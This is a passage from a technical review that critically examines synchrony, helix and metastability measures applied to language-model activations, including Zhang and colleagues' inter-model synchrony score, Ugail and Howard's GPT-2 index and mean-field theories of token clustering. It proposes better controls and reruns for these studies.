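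The attention score depends on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text. In a Llama 2 head, 8 of the 64 pairs rotate with periods between 7 and 20 tokens, which fall inside Ugail and Howard's band. But these rotations only affect which tokens the head attends to, so they don't directly add a wave with the same period to the residual stream.

### Helices in conversations and reasoning

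Conversations have their own cycle because the user and the assistant take turns. In June 2026, a researcher looked for this cycle in a 16-layer Llama model that had written both sides of 50 conversations. Each conversation had five rounds of a user turn followed by an assistant turn. The researcher gave every token a phase that rose from 0 to 0.5 during the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 during the assistant's. Linear probes predicted the phase about as well as they predicted its sine and cosine. The researcher interpreted this as a helix, which combines steady progress with rotation.

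A second analysis reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, without fitting a probe to the phase labels. It then searched for pairs of components that completed one cycle per round and were a quarter of a cycle apart. Two components in layer 12 formed a noisy ellipse when plotted against each other. When the researcher shuffled the order of the activations, the ellipse disappeared and the probes did no better than guessing the average.

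Like Fernando and Guitchounts's shuffling of layers, this control destroys every kind of order, including any effect of position. It also can't show that the model represents turns as a rotation. Suppose one component is high during user turns and low during assistant turns, while another rises steadily through each assistant turn and is zero otherwise. Their one-cycle-per-round waves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, so the pair would pass the test. A better control would keep the order of the activations and place false turn boundaries in continuous text. The researcher acknowledged that rotary embeddings might contribute to the result and that only an intervention could show whether the model uses the pattern.

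In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues found a curve in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen models that makes one full turn over a chain of reasoning, and they tested its effects by intervening. One turn is weak evidence of a rhythm, since steady drift alone can produce it, as in the training runs discussed earlier. Even a straight line has 61% of its variance in the component at one cycle per recording. The interventions are much stronger evidence that the models use the signal. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for it made the outputs significantly longer, and changing the speed of movement along the curve let the researchers control output length. The signal therefore seems to affect how long the models reason, whether or not it is a rhythm. It could also synchronise many channels that don't affect one another.

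### Synchrony between two conversing models

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of synchrony between brains to pairs of language models. They had the models play characters in Sotopia, a simulation of social situations such as haggling over a sofa or choosing what music to play. At each turn, a model received its character's profile and goal along with the dialogue so far. Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations in every layer at the last token of this prompt, just before it replied.

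This gives one vector per layer and turn, and no more than eight turns per conversation, which is too few for a useful phase. They therefore replaced phase-locking with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. For models A and B, they fitted a linear map from A's activations in one layer to B's activations in another when B took its next turn. They then measured $R^2$, the proportion of variance explained, on conversations they had not used for fitting. The score takes the best-predicted layer of B for each layer of A, counts negative values as zero, and averages over A's $L_A$ layers:

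$$\text{Sync}R^2(A\to B) = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{l_A}\max\left(0,\; \max_{l_B} R^2(l_A\to l_B)\right)$$

The final score is the average of this value and the corresponding value for B predicting A.

Zhang and colleagues tested three Mistral and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These formed 21 pairs, including each model paired with a copy of itself. Each pair played 450 scenarios, made from 90 situations with five pairs of characters each, under three random seeds. The researchers fixed the number of samples at 6,500 per pair. Two copies of Llama 3 8B scored 0.75, two copies of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 0.46, and a pair with one of each scored 0.55.

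Two controls support their interpretation. The first replaced A's activations with those of a passive reader, which received the same background and dialogue as A but no instructions to reply. The passive reader scored significantly lower than the active model, which suggests that reading the same material is not enough for synchrony. The second control matched A's activations with B's from one or more turns later. The score fell sharply, whereas a constant similarity should have persisted despite the delay, because the characters, the situation and the models stayed the same.

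Zhang and colleagues also checked whether familiar characters explained the result. The score barely changed in the three model pairs they tried when no pair of characters appeared in both the fitting and test data. In a separate experiment, they partly predicted a model's stated emotion from its partner's activations, although the partner never saw the statement. They suggest that each model may represent the other's state of mind.

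### What the two controls leave open

The main difficulty is that A and B process much of the same text. B's prompt contains all the dialogue in A's prompt plus A's new message. A language model can't access its partner's tone of voice or facial expression, so A can affect B only through its messages. If B's full prompt is held fixed, A's activations have no effect on B's. A high score may therefore mean that both models represent the same dialogue in ways that a linear map can connect. The emotion result has the same explanation, since an angry message can reveal anger without an explicit label.

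A's activations could also predict B's because A's contain information about the message that A is about to write. This would be a real influence of A on B. The score combines this influence with the effect of the earlier dialogue.

The passive-reader control doesn't separate interaction from common input, because the passive reader received a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations before any reply, so the passive and active models would have had identical activations if given the same prompt. The passive reader's lower score must therefore come from the missing instructions. A model that has to answer in character needs to gather the relevant dialogue at the last token, while a passive reader needs it there less. This effect of instructions doesn't require interaction.

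The lagged control changes the amount of shared text. Without a lag, B's prompt contains one message that A had not yet seen. With a lag of one turn, it contains three: A's message, B's reply and A's next message. The decline rules out explanations based only on the situation, the characters or the turn number, because these remain predictable after a delay, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on recent dialogue.

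The way the score treats poor predictions may also exaggerate both declines. Most of the models have 4,096 coordinates per layer, and the fit uses 5,200 samples (80% of 6,500). With independent samples and a negligible ridge penalty, fitting that many coefficients would multiply the unexplained variance on new data by about 4.7. A true relationship that explained 85% of the variance would then score about 0.30, while one that explained 70% would score −0.41, which the formula changes to zero. This is a worst case, and the real overfitting is probably milder, because Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 6,500 samples. Even so, a score of zero doesn't show that two sets of activations are unrelated.

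### Synchrony and social performance

Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with higher synchrony also performed better socially. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the conversations on measures such as whether the characters achieved their goals and behaved believably. The correlation between synchrony and the overall rating was 0.88 for Mistral pairs, 0.89 for mixed pairs and 0.99 for Llama pairs.

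These correlations rest on few models. The six Llama pairs are all combinations of three models, and newer models tended to have both higher synchrony and better ratings. If each pair's synchrony and rating were the averages of its two models' values, the correlation over six pairs would equal the correlation over three models. Even if synchrony and rating were unrelated, three models would produce a correlation of at least 0.99 in either direction about 9% of the time.

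Zhang and colleagues recognised that general ability might explain both variables, so they controlled for scores on two other tests:

| Pairs | No control | Instruction-following | Long-context reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mixed | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the remaining correlations as positive and significant. But with six pairs and one control variable, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Llama's 0.27 is far below this threshold and Mistral's 0.81 is also below it, even if we treat the pairs as independent. Six pairs are also too few to establish that instruction-following explains the whole relationship, but that explanation is plausible because following instructions helps a model stay in character and may also determine which parts of the dialogue it represents at the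 last token.

Zhang and colleagues call the term "neural synchrony" metaphorical and warn against treating it as evidence of consciousness. They also say that their results are correlational and that establishing causation will require interventional experiments.

### Separating shared text from interaction

Some useful controls can reuse existing conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran the same situations and characters with three random seeds, so they could pair A's activations from one run with B's from another at the same turn. These artificial pairs would share everything except the words of the dialogue. If their synchrony score stayed high, the situation and characters would explain most of the synchrony. If it fell, the particular words would matter, but we still wouldn't know whether A's own message mattered.

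To test the effect of A's message, researchers could give B a replacement that another model wrote from the same dialogue. A's activations and the earlier text would stay the same. If A's activations still predicted B's equally well, the shared history would be enough to explain the score. If the prediction became worse, A's activations must have contained information about A's message that the history alone did not provide.

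A fairer passive-reader control would give both models the same prompt except for one sentence, which would either ask for a reply or say that none was needed. The two versions of that sentence should be the same length, and the prompts should end with the same words, so that the recordings come from the same token at the same position. Researchers should also record activations at the dialogue tokens before that sentence. Those activations would be identical in both conditions, because a model can't use later instructions when it processes earlier tokens.

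Matched text is just as important when comparing layers within one model. To compare honest and deceptive instructions, for example, researchers could follow each instruction with the same answer and record the activations over that answer. The instructions should have the same number of tokens so that the answer's tokens occupy the same positions. Differences in the answer's punctuation, repetition or length then could not explain a difference in synchrony, but the instruction would still be a common input to all layers.

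Researchers could test the fitted map between two models directly by adding a small vector to A's activations, letting A write its message, and giving that message to B. The map predicts how B's activations should change. If they moved in the predicted direction more than they did after random changes of the same size to A's activations, the map would describe how A influences B through the conversation.

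## The order parameter and metastability, tested on GPT-2

Whereas the PLV gives one number for a pair of channels, the order parameter R gives a series of values that can change as a text goes on. For $N$ channels with phases $\theta_1(t), \dots, \theta_N(t)$, R and the metastability M are

$$R(t)\,e^{i\psi(t)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j(t)}, \qquad M = \text{std}_t\left[R(t)\right]$$

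Here R is the length of the average arrow and $\psi$ is its direction. M is half of the index that Ugail and Howard calculated for GPT-2-medium, so their results depend on which values of M are meaningful.

### Where R and M come from

In Kuramoto's model, each of the $N$ oscillators has its own natural speed $\omega_j$, and the pulls of all the others on it add up to a single term:

$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt} = \omega_j + K R \sin(\psi - \theta_j)$$

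Here $K$ is the coupling strength. Each oscillator turns towards the average arrow, and the pull grows with R. If a few oscillators happen to line up, R rises and the stronger pull aligns others. When $K$ is small, differences in natural speed keep the phases scattered, but above a critical $K$ a large group locks together. R is therefore part of the mechanism in this model. In a transformer, no block takes R as an input, so R can only summarise activity that has other causes.

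In physics, a metastable state is one that lasts a long time but not forever. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso applied the term to the brain, whose areas neither lock together permanently nor work in isolation. According to *Multistability and metastability*, a metastable system can move from one state to the next without noise or an outside push.

*Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan, 2009) introduced a numerical measure of metastability. The model had eight communities of 32 identical oscillators, with slightly stronger coupling inside communities than between them. Shanahan calculated the variance of R over time for each community, then averaged the eight variances. A community that is always synchronised or always desynchronised scores 0, and one that spends equal time at every level of R scores 1/12, or about 0.083. In one typical run, the communities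 kept falling in and out of synchrony and the score was 0.054, about eight times what unrelated phases would give.

Later studies often use the standard deviation instead of the variance and calculate one R for the whole system. *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* does this with fMRI scans and credits Shanahan. *May the 4C's be with you* mentions a drug experiment that compared R and M between conditions, and a study that used R to predict symptoms of schizophrenia. *Constructing representative group networks from tractography* notes that various computer models of the brain work best at settings that maximise M, and that removing a single node from a model network can change M. Ugail and Howard cite evidence that M falls under anaesthesia and after brain injury, and they expected their index to fall in a damaged or malfunctioning language model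 too.

### The level that unrelated phases reach

At any one moment, R is the length of an average of $N$ arrows, just as a PLV is over $N$ independent samples. If the phases are unrelated, the average of $R^2$ is therefore $1/N$ and the mean of R is $\sqrt{\pi/(4N)}$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, which gives

$$\text{mean}(R) \approx \frac{0.886}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad M \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}-\frac{\pi}{4N}} \approx \frac{0.463}{\sqrt{N}}$$

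| Unrelated channels | Mean R | M |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.222 | 0.116 |
| 32 | 0.157 | 0.082 |
| 64 | 0.111 | 0.058 |
| 128 | 0.078 | 0.041 |

*Emergence of metastability in frustrated oscillatory networks* (2024) accordingly treats an R of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ as a sign of incoherent motion. M can also be misleadingly high when there are very few channels. Shanahan warned that two uncoupled oscillators with different frequencies repeatedly pass through every level of R without being metastable. Their M is 0.31, higher than the 0.29 of a system that spends equal time at every level.

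Even weak synchrony would raise M well above its chance level, as long as the channels move in the same direction. The average of $R^2$ is $1/N + (1-1/N)\,c$, where $c$ is the average cosine of the phase difference over all pairs of channels. If 128 Gaussian channels share a weak common signal that gives every pair a correlation of 0.064, then $c$ is about 0.05 and M is about 0.11, nearly three times its chance level.

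### Does a standard deviation measure metastability?

Some neuroscientists doubt that M measures what its name suggests. Hancock, Rosas, Kelso and colleagues (2024) write in *Metastability demystified* that researchers in their field often use the concept heuristically and "sometimes inaccurately".

Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, compared the competing definitions to find what they had in common. They concluded that a metastable regime is a long but finite period with its own distinctive dynamics. Their simplest example is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Left alone, the ball settles permanently in one of them. If it keeps getting random kicks, it stays in one valley for a long time, moves to the other, and later moves back. What counts as "long" depends on the system, so they suggest measuring the probability that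 the ball stays where it is.

M doesn't measure how long periods of synchrony or desynchrony last. Shuffling the values of R in time doesn't change their standard deviation, so M can't distinguish a system that stays synchronised for 100 tokens and then desynchronised for 100 from one that switches rapidly between the two. R can also vary without metastability. *Quantitative evaluation of simulated functional brain networks in graph theoretical analysis* applies M to a simulated brain made of basic Kuramoto oscillators, but acknowledges that this model has no true metastability. The model's R varies because the system is close to the onset of synchrony, where fluctuations are large.

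Language models do have regimes that fit the definition of Rossi and colleagues. For example, GPT-2 can get stuck repeating a phrase. Farid found that its chance of escaping depends on the sampling temperature in the same way that a particle's chance of escaping from a well depends on physical temperature. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. But M could fail to detect such a regime. A loop of ten tokens gives nearly every channel the same rhythm, so the differences between their filtered phases stay constant. If the loop filled the whole recording, R would be constant and M would be close to 0.

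### Five ways of running GPT-2

Ugail and Howard compared five conditions, with 15 generated texts of 256 tokens in each:

- **Structured reasoning:** GPT-2-medium received prompts such as a request to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The temperature was 1.0, and the model chose among the 50 most likely tokens.
- **Repetition:** The prompts asked the model to repeat a word or phrase, at a temperature of 0.7.
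- **Noisy sampling:** The prompts were the same as for reasoning, but the temperature was 2.5 and the model chose among 200 tokens.
- **Head pruning:** The researchers removed 12 of the 16 attention heads from each of the last four blocks, then used the reasoning prompts and settings.
- **Weight noise:** They instead added random noise to the weights of those four blocks, with a tenth of the standard deviation of each weight matrix.

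They calculated M from the filtered phases of the 128 channels described earlier, 32 from each of four blocks. The other half of their index comes from the Hurst exponent $H$, which describes how strongly a channel's fluctuations persist. To estimate it, they used detrended fluctuation analysis on the unfiltered channels:

1. Subtract the channel's mean and form a running total of its values.
2. Cut the running total into windows of $s$ tokens, where $s$ is 4, 8, 16 or 32.
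3. Fit a straight line in each window and measure the typical distance of the running total from the line. The average over windows is $F(s)$.
4. Find the exponent $H$ for which $F(s)$ grows most nearly like $s^H$.

If a channel's values are independent, the running total is a random walk and $H$ should be 0.5, so doubling the window multiplies $F$ by about 1.41. If high values tend to follow high values, the total drifts further from its starting point and $H$ is larger. When $H$ is 0.7, doubling the window multiplies $F$ by about 1.62.

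Ugail and Howard averaged $H$ over the 128 channels and converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value they took from reports on waking brains:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left[-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2\cdot 0.15^2}\right]$$

They then standardised $H_{\text{eff}}$ and M over all 75 trials, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and averaged the two results to get the index $\Psi'$. This index is relative and averages 0 over the 75 trials. Standardising also enlarges small differences, so if M barely varies from trial to trial, even a tiny shift in it can change $\Psi'$ noticeably.

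| Condition | $H$ | $H_{\text{eff}}$ | M | $\Psi'$ ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Head pruning | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

Structured reasoning had the highest metastability index (M) and repetition the lowest. Ugail and Howard interpret the higher M during reasoning as flexible coordination, with frequent transitions between synchronised and desynchronised states. They compare the lower M during repetition to rigid brain states. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* later interpreted high M the same way.

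### M is at its chance level in every condition

The five values of M range from 0.039 to 0.041, and 128 unrelated phases would give 0.041. The recordings are short, with only about 26 independent moments per trial, which makes the standard deviation of R slightly too small on average. We should therefore expect about 0.040, which is an even closer match.

The differences between conditions are also no larger than chance would produce. With 26 independent moments, M would vary between trials by about 0.006, so the average of 15 trials would have a standard error of about 0.0016. Five such averages from identical conditions would typically span about 0.0036, and the reported range is 0.002.

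These numbers therefore give little evidence of transitions between synchronised and desynchronised states. If the phases are unrelated, R stays around 0.08 and exceeds 0.2 less than 1% of the time, so there is no synchronised state to move into. The average of R would help confirm this, but the results include only its standard deviation.

A chance-level M suggests that the average cosine $c$ over the 8,128 pairs of channels is close to 0, probably within about 0.001. The channels could still be strongly linked, because positive and negative links can cancel in the average. We should expect about as many negative links as positive ones, since the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary.

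M also depends on how researchers choose the channels. If they recorded the same 32 coordinates in all four blocks, the skip connection would make each coordinate resemble itself in the other blocks. With the phase-locking values calculated earlier for an idealised stream (0.61, 0.42 and 0.29 for layers that are 3, 6 and 9 apart), M would be about 0.064 even if the blocks ignored their input. The reported 0.04 suggests that Ugail and Howard drew different coordinates in each block. Using the same coordinates might have increased M by more than half without any change in the model, far more than any difference between their conditions.

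### What the Hurst exponent contributes

Repetition and head pruning have the same M (0.039), but their indices are −0.575 and 0.167. Almost all of this gap must therefore come from $H_{\text{eff}}$, which is 0.891 for repetition and 0.987 for head pruning. Ugail and Howard attribute the low index for repetition mainly to its reduced M, but head pruning reduced M just as much.

The $H_{\text{eff}}$ scores are also surprising, because noisy sampling scores lower than structured reasoning even though its average $H$ of 0.691 is closer to the supposed optimum of 0.7 than reasoning's 0.721. This is possible because the researchers scored each trial before averaging, and the score penalises values on both sides of 0.7. If $H$ follows a bell curve within each condition, its standard deviation between trials must be about 0.014 for reasoning, 0.05 for noisy sampling and 0.07 for repetition. Reasoning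 therefore does better on this half of the index because its $H$ varies less between trials. This may simply be because its ten prompts all ask for an explanation, which leads to more similar texts.

It is also unclear why 0.7 should be the best value for a transformer. With windows as short as 4 tokens, the method overestimates $H$, and we calculate that independent random values would give about 0.57 instead of 0.5. That corresponds to an $H_{\text{eff}}$ of about 0.7, so pure noise would already get most of the maximum score. GPT-2's position vectors may raise $H$ further, because their slow waves look like persistent fluctuations and this part of the analysis has no filter to remove them. Ugail and Howard describe 0.7 as a heuristic, for lack of a principled way to calibrate the scale for transformers.

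### Damage downstream of the recordings

Head pruning and weight noise affected blocks 20 to 23, while the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Within a pass, information moves only from lower blocks to higher ones, so the damage could change the recordings only by changing which tokens the model generated. If the intact and damaged models processed the same text, their recordings would be identical.

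The same applies to temperature, which only affects the choice of tokens. All five conditions used the same undamaged weights in the first ten blocks, so every difference in the table comes from the prompts and the generated texts. At most, the experiment shows that a damaged model writes text that produces slightly different activity in the undamaged blocks, not that damage impairs coordination inside the network.

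Ugail and Howard mention this, call the effects "propagated" changes, and recommend recording the damaged blocks directly. They also label the four recorded blocks as early to late stages of processing, but all four are in the first half of GPT-2-medium's 24 blocks.

The structured reasoning condition is defined by its prompts, and the index doesn't depend on whether the model reasoned. GPT-2-medium wasn't trained to follow instructions. Farid found that GPT-2 writes coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures between repetition and incoherence, and that for some prompts it doesn't do so at any temperature. It would be useful to know how many of the 15 reasoning texts contain a valid argument, and how many of the repetition texts repeat anything. The repetition texts' average M of 0.039 suggests that few of them were loops with a period of around ten tokens. If a quarter of them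 had been, the average would have been about 0.030. Loops of one or two tokens wouldn't lower M in this way, because their frequency lies outside the filter's band.

### The statistical tests don't match the table

Ugail and Howard compared structured reasoning with each of the four other conditions and corrected for multiple comparisons. Only the difference from noisy sampling remained significant ($t$ = 4.98). The difference from repetition had an uncorrected $p$ of 0.026 and was not significant after correction. The differences from the two damaged models were not significant even before correction ($p$ = 0.113 and 0.125). The abstract describes reasoning as consistently higher, which is true of the averages, but only one of the four differences was significant after correction.

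The tests are also hard to reconcile with the table. An analysis of variance computes $F$, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them. The means and standard errors in the table give an $F$ of about 23, but the text reports 3.75. The reported $F$ implies that the condition explains 18% of the variance in the index, while the table implies about 56%. The largest discrepancy among the pairwise tests is in the comparison of reasoning with repetition, where the table implies a $t$ of 7.9 and the text reports 2.48.

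A larger standard error for repetition would explain nearly all of this. If it is about 0.39 instead of 0.098, with smaller adjustments elsewhere, the reported $F$ and the four $t$ values fit the means in the table. A few extreme repetition trials could make the standard error that large, and they would also help explain why that condition's $H_{\text{eff}}$ is so far below the value for its average $H$. But the interquartile ranges in the text agree with the smaller standard error.

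Standardisation allows another check, because each half of the index has a variance of 1 across all 75 trials. Their average therefore has a variance of $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between $H_{\text{eff}}$ and M. The table's errors imply an $r$ of about −0.57, while the reported tests imply about 0.36. Both are possible, though a strong negative correlation would be odd for two measures that are supposed to rise together in well-organised activity. The 75 individual scores would show which set of numbers is right.

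The number of independent trials is also uncertain. Ugail and Howard drew 15 prompts at random from a set of 10, with repeats allowed, so each condition probably contained only about eight different prompts. They note that texts from the same prompt may resemble each other and suggest a statistical model that accounts for this.

### What the robustness checks support

Ugail and Howard recalculated the index with fewer layers and fewer channels. Repetition always had the lowest average. In five random selections of 64 channels, its average ranged from −0.85 to −0.49, while no other condition fell below −0.25. The difference is therefore spread over many channels. Since repetition differs mainly in $H_{\text{eff}}$, the natural explanation is that repetitive text affects the persistence of fluctuations throughout the stream.

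Structured reasoning's position is less stable. Across the same five selections, its score ranged from 0.20 to 0.41, while head pruning's ranged from 0.18 to 0.36. With channels from blocks 1 and 4 only, head pruning scored 0.44 and reasoning 0.20, so removing heads appeared to increase the index. Ugail and Howard warn against interpreting this as an improvement and suggest the altered text might be responsible.

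WNY Chamber's *No, AI isn't conscious* covers two preprints by the same researchers and describes a similar effect. In some settings, removing components from GPT-2 raised its score but made its text worse. Ugail concludes that such measures detect complex activity, not consciousness. If damage can raise the score while performance falls, a high score isn't a reliable sign that a model is working well either.

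All these checks reuse the same 75 texts, so they can't show that the ranking would hold for new ones. They also leave out the most informative comparison, which is between unstandardised M at 128 channels and at 32. Chance-level M should double over that range, from 0.041 to 0.082, but M would hardly change if it came from fluctuations that many channels shared. Standardising M separately for each selection hides this difference, and comparing the unstandardised values would not need a new experiment.

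### The same index on real brains

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation*, later applied a related index to EEG. It combines $H_{\text{eff}}$ and M with a measure of how the phase of slow rhythms relates to the strength of fast ones. They first tested it on simulated 16-channel recordings with adjustable coupling. M was 0.242 in a simulation of wakefulness with strong coupling. Without coupling it was 0.112, close to the 0.116 that the chance formula gives for 16 channels with unrelated phases. M can therefore detect coupling when enough channels share it.

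M did much worse on real recordings of 30 healthy adults. Ugail and Howard scored how well it distinguished wakefulness from sleep, using the probability that a randomly chosen waking average is higher than a randomly chosen sleeping one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. M scored 0.60 for wakefulness against N2 (a stage of light sleep) and 0.62 for wakefulness against REM sleep, in which most vivid dreams occur. The power of the alpha rhythm alone scored 0.94 and 0.78. The recordings had only two channels, so R depended only on the phase difference between them, and Ugail and Howard don't treat the result as a real test of large-scale metastability.

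The study also undermines the choice of 0.7 as the ideal Hurst exponent, because the same method gave about 1.07 for the waking brain. In the GPT-2 study, Ugail and Howard had associated values above 1 with the rigid activity of some anaesthetised brains. On their GPT-2 scale, 1.07 would give an $H_{\text{eff}}$ of only 0.05, far below the score for random noise.

For real EEG, Ugail and Howard therefore centred the score on each person's own waking value. The complete index separated wakefulness from sleep almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 and above, but they acknowledge that this calibration favours wakefulness by design. The index scored 0.58 between N2 and REM sleep, where neither stage has this advantage. A transformer has no equivalent of a waking baseline, so the calibration can't be applied to one.

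### What a decisive rerun would include

A new experiment should separate the effect of damage from the effect of text. Researchers could collect texts from the intact and damaged models, then run every text through both models and record all 24 blocks. Any difference between the models on the same text would come from the damage. Blocks 1 to 19 should show no difference, so they would also serve as a simple check on the recording. A difference in M from block 20 onwards would be the first evidence that damage changes synchrony inside GPT-2.

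They should report the average of R and the unstandardised M for different numbers of channels. They should calculate both within a single block so that the skip connection can't inflate them. Using all 1,024 coordinates of a block would lower the chance level of M to about 0.014 and make weak alignment easier to see. Because the signs are arbitrary, they should also repeat the analysis with doubled phases, as described earlier, or with a measure that doesn't depend on the axes.

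More trials are needed if the expected differences are as small as those in the first experiment. With a standard deviation of 0.006 between trials, researchers would need about 140 texts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.002 in M. Texts that nearly fill GPT-2's context window of 1,024 tokens would reduce this to about 35, because each would contain roughly four times as many independent moments. Every text should have its own prompt.

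Ugail and Howard propose comparing conditions whose outputs are equally unpredictable, since a high temperature changes much more than the quality of reasoning. A further comparison would use only statistics of the text, such as its rate of repetition and the variety of its words. If these statistics predicted $\Psi'$ equally well, there would be no need to record activations.

The index also needs to be tested against performance. The best way is to keep the prompts and temperature the same and check whether texts with higher scores contain better answers. GPT-2 would be a poor subject because it rarely completes a proof, but open models that succeed on some attempts and fail on others would provide plenty of correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

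## Synchronisation in the equations of attention

An order parameter that averages over tokens suits transformers better than the one Ugail and Howard computed, which averages over filtered coordinates. In a simplified model of attention, the token-based parameter determines how fast the tokens move towards each other.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles that move as they pass through the layers. Normalisation gives every token's vector the same length, so the particles move on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The paper treats depth as continuous time, as if the network had a huge number of layers that each made a tiny change.

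Their main model has one attention head and no MLPs, and every token can attend to every other. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are all the identity, so attention compares and copies the vectors themselves. Token $i$ then moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,x_j\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

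Here $x_i\cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, and $\beta$ sets how much more weight attention gives to similar tokens. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all tokens, in which the tokens most similar to it have the most weight. $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of this average that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere.

In two dimensions, each token is just an angle $\theta_i$. If we also replace the denominator of $A_{ij}$ with $n$, the equation becomes

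$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\cos(\theta_j-\theta_i)}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

When $\beta$ is 0, this is Kuramoto's model with a coupling strength of 1 and no natural speeds. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) notes that other attention functions lead to the Kuramoto–Daido model, which allows any periodic function in place of the sine.

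Without natural speeds, nothing oscillates, so synchronisation here means only that the angles become equal. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) uses "synchronization" and "clustering" interchangeably. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) says that the two-dimensional case has no direct practical relevance to transformers but is useful for intuition.

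### An order parameter for tokens

The matching order parameter is the length of the average token vector, after dividing each vector by its own length:

$$R = \left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}\right\|, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}$$

The second formula is the one given earlier for phases, except that $c$ is now the average cosine between two different tokens. For 64 tokens with an average cosine of 0.5, $R^2$ is 32.5/64, so R is about 0.71. If the tokens pointed in unrelated directions, $c$ would be about 0 and R would be about 0.125. For a given number of tokens, R contains the same information as the average cosine.

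In the simplified model, R also affects the motion. When $\beta$ is 0, every token attends equally to all tokens, so it moves towards their plain average, which has length R. A token at an angle $\varphi$ to that average moves at a speed of $R\sin\varphi$, as in Kuramoto's model. Geshkovski and colleagues also worked out how the cosine changes when it is the same for every pair. For $\beta = 0$, their equation simplifies to

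$$\frac{d(R^2)}{dt} = 2R^2\,(1-R^2)$$

Alignment therefore speeds up further alignment. For 64 tokens that start at right angles to each other, R rises from 0.125 to 0.71 by $t \approx 2.1$ and to 0.99 by $t \approx 4.0$.

This R compares the tokens at one layer, whereas the R computed from filtered coordinates compares the coordinates at one token. It changes with depth instead of along the text, and it requires no filter or Hilbert transform. Because it is based on cosines, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Farid computes it for the residual stream entering each block of GPT-2.

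### The clustering theorem and its assumptions

Two or more tokens in at least three dimensions converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any $\beta \ge 0$. Rigollet traces this theorem to earlier work on synchronisation on spheres.

The proof uses an energy, which averages $e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens and is largest when all tokens coincide. The motion can only increase this energy, so the tokens must eventually settle into an arrangement where the energy stops changing. Every such arrangement except full clustering is a saddle, where some small displacement would let the energy rise again. The starting arrangements that end at a saddle have probability zero.

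Tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere. Randomly placed tokens always do when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, for example with 256 tokens in GPT-2-medium's 1,024 dimensions. This result holds for any fixed query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is still the identity.

Rigollet calculates that clustering is much slower in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which normalise only each block's input. In the equal-angle model, $1-c$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ instead of $e^{-2t}$, because the vectors in the stream grow longer, so each update turns them less.

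When $\beta$ is large, the tokens form several clusters before converging to a single point. The clusters take a time roughly proportional to $\beta$ to form, last for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$, and merge in successive steps. Geshkovski and colleagues posed this as an open question after seeing two clusters for $\beta = 4$ and three for $\beta = 9$ in simulations on a circle, and Rigollet describes a later proof.

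These clusters are metastable by Rossi and colleagues' definition because they last a long but finite time. M would not detect them, because R hardly changes while the clusters stay in place. Farid points out that a network of finite depth may remain in this intermediate state through all its layers. The theory's more relevant prediction for a real model is therefore several long-lived clusters rather than one point.

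### Synchronisation by noise

*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) adds MLPs back to the equations. It studies untrained networks, in which the MLP weights are random and independent from layer to layer, but every token within a layer goes through the same MLP. Two nearby tokens therefore receive nearly the same random push, and many such pushes over successive layers can bring all tokens together.

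This is an extreme case of common input, since it works even when attention is off and no information passes between tokens.

Agazzi and colleagues proved that, in the limit of many layers and wide MLPs, the expected gap between the energy and its maximum shrinks exponentially if the shared noise outweighs any repulsion from attention. Let $\kappa(c)$ be the covariance between an MLP's outputs for two tokens with cosine $c$. The theorem requires

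$$(d-1)\,\kappa'(1) < (d-3)\,\kappa(1)$$

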